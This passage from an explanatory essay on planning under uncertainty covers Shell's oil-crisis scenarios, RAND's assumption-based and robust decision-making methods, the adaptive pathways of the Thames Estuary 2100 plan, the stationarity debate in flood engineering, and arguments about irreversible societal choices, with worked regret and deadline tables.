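In 1973 the team therefore dropped the B family and made the disruption, which it called "the rapids", its expected case. For managers who were still optimistic, it added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or 15 years late. Shell could use these to estimate how much it would regret preparing too early. Bringing a new oil facility into service typically took five years, and paying it off took 15.

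Wack's team told exploration managers that they would soon lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and shippers that their industries would soon become low-growth. Until then, a year or two of normal growth had absorbed any excess capacity in refining and shipping, as it had in the electricity industry. The team also simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary recession, which led Shell to prepare for a much deeper downturn than it otherwise would have.

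Shell gave its national companies more freedom to decide, because the shock would affect each country differently. According to Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning*, Shell also invested in equipment that turns heavy fuels, which have substitutes, into light fuels, which are harder to replace.

The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the A scenarios. The wrong date mattered less than it would have in a forecast, because Shell had prepared for the disruption to come at any of several points in the business cycle.

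It is hard to say how much credit the scenarios deserve, because Wack was describing his own work and nobody can know how Shell would have done without it. He also reports that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still had doubts. The scenarios may have helped most then, by giving managers around the world a shared explanation of what was happening. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise argues that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future.

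Later research is mixed. In an experiment with graduate students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made people less likely to be swayed by how a problem was worded. But Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who imagined many detailed futures came to see too many of them as likely, giving them probabilities that totalled more than 100 per cent. A planner who uses scenarios should therefore check that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent before comparing costs.

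There is less evidence that scenarios improve a company's results. *Four decades of business scenarios* concludes that scenarios influenced corporate decisions when the team that wrote them stayed together to act on what it had foreseen. *MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East* argues that scenario planning is seldom enough unless a company also monitors outside change and adapts its strategy.

### Assumption-based planning

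Scenarios can be hard to connect to an organisation's actual plan. Analysts at RAND, a US research institute, developed a method for the US Army that starts from the plan itself. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Identify the ones that could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
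3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if the planner would prefer that).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses the example of a dinner date to explain the last two steps. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action.

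An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly were the assumption false. The Army assumed, for example, that it would fight alongside other countries' forces. Allies matter a great deal in a war, but the Army's plan would have worked without them, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would work well was important, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they had worked poorly.

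Dewar and his colleagues examined the Army's September 1990 draft concept of how it would fight in the future. They and the officers who had written it agreed on 23 assumptions, but the documents stated only 15. One of the eight unstated assumptions was that long-range weapons would be effective. Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, but Dewar and his colleagues say they are likely to be the most useful.

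To find out what might change, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before deciding what the Army should look like. This kept the experts from simply extending current events, and their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. One question was whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. The researchers paired it with the assumption that the Army would keep its main role in global stability.

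A US electricity utility could have used the same method in 1970. Part of its list might have looked like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new plant lowers the average cost of power | The cost of new capacity rises two years in a row | Agree on a standard design with regulators | Buy sites for smaller plants that take less time to build |
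| Demand grows by 7 per cent a year | Sales grow 3 points less than forecast two years in a row | Sign long contracts with large customers | Negotiate the right to stop construction at a fixed cost |
| Fuel stays cheap | Oil producers restrict output | Sign long supply contracts | Build plants that can burn more than one fuel |

The cost of new capacity began to rise around 1970, so a utility with this list could have started to reconsider by about 1972, before demand fell short.

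Good signposts can be hard to find. Dewar and his colleagues considered a world in which the United Nations had taken over the United States' peacekeeping role. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and even seven in a row might not. The planner has to decide in advance how many interventions would be enough, or people will argue about each one as it happens.

Shell found a clearer signpost when it considered building a gas platform for the Troll field off Norway. The project depended on the price of gas, which might collapse if Western Europe dropped an informal agreement to buy no more than 35 per cent of its oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners reasoned that only a reform movement in Moscow could lead to this, and identified likely leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow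 as his chief economic adviser.

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning improves results. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. The company was somewhat less surprised, but not fully prepared. Dewar and his colleagues accept that a planning method can't be proved to work in the short term, because no one runs a competing plan alongside it. Even so, the first two steps take little effort, and any organisation with a written plan can try them.

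### Robust decision making

A planner who knows that an assumption might fail still has to choose a plan, and comparing expected costs works badly if people cannot agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan performs in a range of plausible futures. They then look for the conditions in which a plan does badly and try to improve it.

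One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan for that future would have cost. Suppose a town can build a small power plant, a large one, or a small one with room for a second unit. The table gives costs in millions of dollars, with regrets in brackets:

| Plan | Demand stays flat | Demand grows steadily | Demand surges | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
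| Small plant | 100 (0) | 170 (0) | 400 (140) | 140 |
| Large plant | 250 (150) | 250 (80) | 260 (0) | 150 |
| Small plant with room to expand | 130 (30) | 190 (20) | 310 (50) | 50 |

The expandable plant is the robust plan because its largest regret is $50 million, about a third of the largest regret for either of the other two plans. A planner who chose the cheapest plan for the most likely future would never choose it, because it is not the cheapest in any of the three futures.

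Planners can bring in probabilities afterwards. If flat demand and steady growth are equally likely, the expandable plant has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of a surge is between about 22 and 64 per cent. Two planners who put that chance at 25 and 60 per cent can therefore agree on the same plan.

But minimizing worst-case regret is a poor rule if a surge is very unlikely. If the chance of a surge is 1 per cent, the expandable plant costs about $24 million more on average than the small one. The planner must then decide whether the protection is worth that much, as with the earlier cost-loss rule.

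Lempert and David Groves used the method in a 2010 study of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California. They tested its long-term plan against many combinations of climate, costs and supplies. The plan did worst when the climate became much drier, imported water declined more than expected and less rain reached the groundwater. The agency could therefore monitor these three conditions without having to agree on a single climate forecast.

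A chapter summarised in RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* uses robust decision making to look for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would reduce greenhouse gas emissions under many different assumptions.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames Estuary

The expandable plant is robust because the town can postpone part of its decision. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) extend this idea to a sequence of decisions in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. For each measure, planners estimate the conditions in which it will no longer meet the plan's objectives, then list the measures that could replace it. They draw the result like a metro map, showing several routes to the same goal and the points where they can switch from one measure to another.

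The Dutch researchers call the point at which a measure stops being good enough an "adaptation tipping point". A measure can reach this point without the kind of tipping point described for lakes. For example, a flood wall can become too low without the river entering a new stable state.

In one example, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four possible replacements would meet the targets for the rest of the century in every scenario. A third would meet them for only about five years, so the planner would soon have to switch again. The fourth would meet them for the rest of the century in all but one scenario. A planner may still choose it if it is much cheaper, while making sure the other replacements remain available.

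London's flood defences are the best-known real case. After the floods of 1953, it took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and improve the other defences. The barrier's gates close against storm tides from the North Sea. In 2012, the Environment Agency, the government body responsible for flood defence in England, published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers the rest of the century.

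Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, describe how the planners decided when to act. They choose an indicator, such as sea level, and a threshold at which a new measure has to be in place. They then work back by the lead time:

years left to decide = (threshold − current level) / yearly rise − lead time

Suppose the sea can rise another 40 centimetres before a barrier is inadequate, and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build:

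| Sea-level rise per year | Years until the threshold | Years left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 50 | 20 |
| 10 mm | 40 | 10 |
| 12 mm | 33 | 3 |
| 16 mm | 25 | 5 years too late |

If the sea rises 50% faster than expected, the time left to decide drops from 20 years to three. Planners who are unsure of the rate therefore have to decide earlier than their best estimate suggests. Designing the barrier and securing land in advance can shorten the lead time.

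On the Thames, when one measure reaches its limit, planners often need another. Upstream walls protect London against ordinary high tides, and the barrier protects it against storm tides. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close for more ordinary high tides, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes it less reliable. At the design stage, planners set a limit of 70 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls lets higher tides pass, so the barrier closes less often.

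The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, updated in December 2025, gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What has to be ready |
|---|---|
| 2040 | A decision on the barrier's future, and downstream defences about 30 to 60 cm higher |
| 2050 | Some upstream defences about 50 cm higher |
| 2070 | The chosen barrier option in operation, and downstream defences another 100 to 150 cm higher |
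| 2090 | Some upstream defences another 50 cm higher |
| 2120 | A barrier with locks and a second set of gates |

The last step replaces raising the walls again, because the agency thinks higher walls would change the riverside too much. The barrier would then keep out many ordinary high tides, while locks let boats through. Much later, London may need a permanently closed barrage. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* (Hall, Harvey and Manning) identifies two critical thresholds for the period up to 2300. At one of them, London would need pumps as well as a movable barrier.

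The rate of sea-level rise affects the deadlines in the plan but not the heights. The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. A review published in 2021 found that sea-level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that flood defences were deteriorating faster.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full update moved the deadline for raising upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. The update also brought the decision on the barrier forward by ten years, to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. For the downstream defences, it allows 10 to 15 years of planning instead of five. The original plan therefore needed correcting partly because it had allowed too little time to plan the work.

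The update also changed which options looked best. In 2012 the agency favoured upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. Four options now have very similar costs and benefits, so the agency is keeping all of them open. To do this, it has to secure land for each one in an area where land is in high demand, and most of that land may never be needed.

Adaptive pathways suit the Thames because planners know what is likely to change and can measure it, even though they don't know how fast it will change. Sea level also usually rises slowly enough for reviews every ten years to keep up. The method would be less useful if a threshold depended on something nobody was monitoring, or if conditions could change completely between reviews. Ramsbottom and Reeder warn that even on the Thames, some changes may not show up in the measurements until it is too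 late to respond, so they recommend close contact with climate scientists as well as regular monitoring.

### The stationarity dispute in water planning

Water engineers traditionally estimate flood risk from past records. A "100-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The calculation assumes stationarity, meaning that a river's flow varies from year to year but within fixed limits. In "Stationarity Is Dead: Whither Water Management?" (2008), Christopher Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had made this assumption unsafe. They wanted engineers to use models in which the probabilities change over time.

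Critics agreed that the climate was changing but doubted that engineers had anything better to use. In "Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?" (2011), Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn pointed out that natural flows can stay high or low for decades, which makes a real trend hard to recognise. They argued that a simple model with known flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that nobody can check. Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby (2015) added that a model with changing probabilities has more numbers to estimate, so its results can be more uncertain.

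A simple calculation shows when the critics are right. Suppose a river's yearly peak flow averages 1,000 cubic metres per second and typically varies by 300 from year to year. An engineer has 50 years of data and wants to estimate the average peak 30 years after the record ends. The engineer can either use the average of the record or fit a straight trend line and extend it:

| True yearly increase in peak flow | Typical error using the past average | Typical error extending the trend line |
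|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 166 |
| 1.5 | 92 | 166 |
| 3 | 169 | 166 |
| 6 | 330 | 166 |

If peak flows are truly increasing by 1.5 a year, stationarity is false, but an engineer who assumes it still makes a much smaller error than one who extends the trend. Extending the trend becomes the better choice only when peak flows rise by about 3 a year, or 15 per cent of their average over the whole record. A test that finds a break is therefore not enough reason to replace a model.

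However, engineers can use climate physics as well as the river's record to estimate the trend. If climate physics gave the yearly increase to within about 1 cubic metre per second, the typical error would drop from 166 to about 69. The changing model would then be better for any true increase above 1 a year. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well climate models predict changes in a particular river. These models are more reliable for temperature and global sea level than for local rainfall and floods.

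The critics are right that a new model should outperform the old one before replacing it, but engineers can allow for change before then. A dam built only for past floods may be hard to enlarge later. Giving a flood wall stronger foundations than it needs today costs little extra and leaves room to add height. Engineers should spend more on designs that others can change later when the trend is less certain.

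### Futures that nobody listed

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the right futures. In the power plant example, the town's calculation assumes that regulators will let it build the second unit. Suppose demand surges but they refuse. The expandable plant then costs $430 million, because the town paid for space it cannot use. The small plant costs $400 million and the large one still costs $260 million:

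| Plan | Largest regret in the first three futures | Regret if the town cannot expand | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Large plant | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Small plant with room to expand | 50 | 170 | 170 |

With this one extra future, the expandable plant has the largest worst-case regret of the three, and the rule now favours the small plant. Running the model thousands of times with different demand figures would not have shown this, because every run would have assumed that the town could expand.

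Haasnoot and colleagues note that a fixed plan is likely to fail if the future differs from the ones its planners considered, even if they designed it to do acceptably in all of them. Dewar accepts that nobody can identify every way a plan might fail. Forecasting a range does not solve the problem either, as the Northwest's planners found when electricity demand stayed nearly flat.

In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart argue that major international scenario studies also have a "continuity bias" that leaves out the most important possibilities. Studies of climate, energy and biodiversity mostly consider futures that develop gradually from present trends, and omit both social collapse and deep social change. This is partly because analysts calibrate their models to gradual historical trends, and partly because political pressure discourages results that decision-makers would reject. They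 wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they cite as an example of a sudden break.

Their complaint about the models is convincing, since a model that cannot represent collapse cannot show how likely it is. But adding more dramatic scenarios can also mislead, because people who imagine a future in detail tend to overestimate its probability, as Tetlock's experts did. Raskin also has a stake in the matter, because he has long promoted the deep social change that he says the studies leave out.

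Planners can reduce the problem without listing every possible future. They can show their list of assumptions to people who did not write it. According to Dewar, newcomers often notice assumptions that seemed too obvious to mention, including some of the most important ones. Planners can also watch forecast errors, which may show that something has changed before anyone knows what. Spare money, staff or capacity helps with many problems that nobody predicted, though keeping it in reserve costs money every year.

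### When choices may become permanent

In "Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark" (2007), Nick Bostrom discusses why structural changes caused by technology are hard to judge in advance. Their long-term effects are unpredictable, and it is often unclear how much anyone's decisions can influence them. These changes may also alter culture, and perhaps human nature, so the people who live with the results may have different values from the people who planned for them.

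A regret table cannot handle this last difficulty, because it measures losses against fixed goals. If one generation rates the loss from a future at 100 and the next rates it at 20, the planner has to decide whose figure to use before comparing any plans. The planner can avoid settling that question now by leaving later generations able to change course.

Some choices may take that ability away. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill compares a society in transition to molten glass, which is easy to shape while hot but keeps its shape once it cools. One of his examples is ancient China, where several schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty favoured Confucianism, which then remained influential for about two thousand years. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same reasoning to argue for an early agreement between countries on AI.

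A temporary arrangement can be worthwhile despite its losses. Suppose a society must choose between two permanent institutions and has no idea which is better. Choosing the wrong one means a loss of 10 a year compared with the right one. If the society chooses now, its expected loss over 100 years is 500. If it instead uses a temporary arrangement for ten years, it loses 6 a year but then has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly. Its expected loss is 60 over the first ten years and 90 over the remaining 90 years, or 150 in all.

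A temporary arrangement can also become permanent. If this one has a 50 per cent chance of never ending, the expected loss rises to 375, which is still less than 500. But waiting achieves nothing if somebody else makes the permanent choice in the meantime.

The argument for keeping choices open has a weakness. Someone who believes the next few years will settle the future has a strong reason to impose their own preferences before others do. If several groups reason this way, they may bring about the early, permanent choice they all feared. A group is less likely to rush if it is confident that its rivals are waiting too, so an agreement to wait needs a way for each side to check on the others.

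It is also uncertain how often choices become permanent. Confucianism lasted a very long time, but people reinterpreted it many times, and most governments and constitutions have not lasted nearly as long. History shows that some early choices are hard to reverse, but not that any have been impossible to reverse. But under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of permanence can justify preparing.
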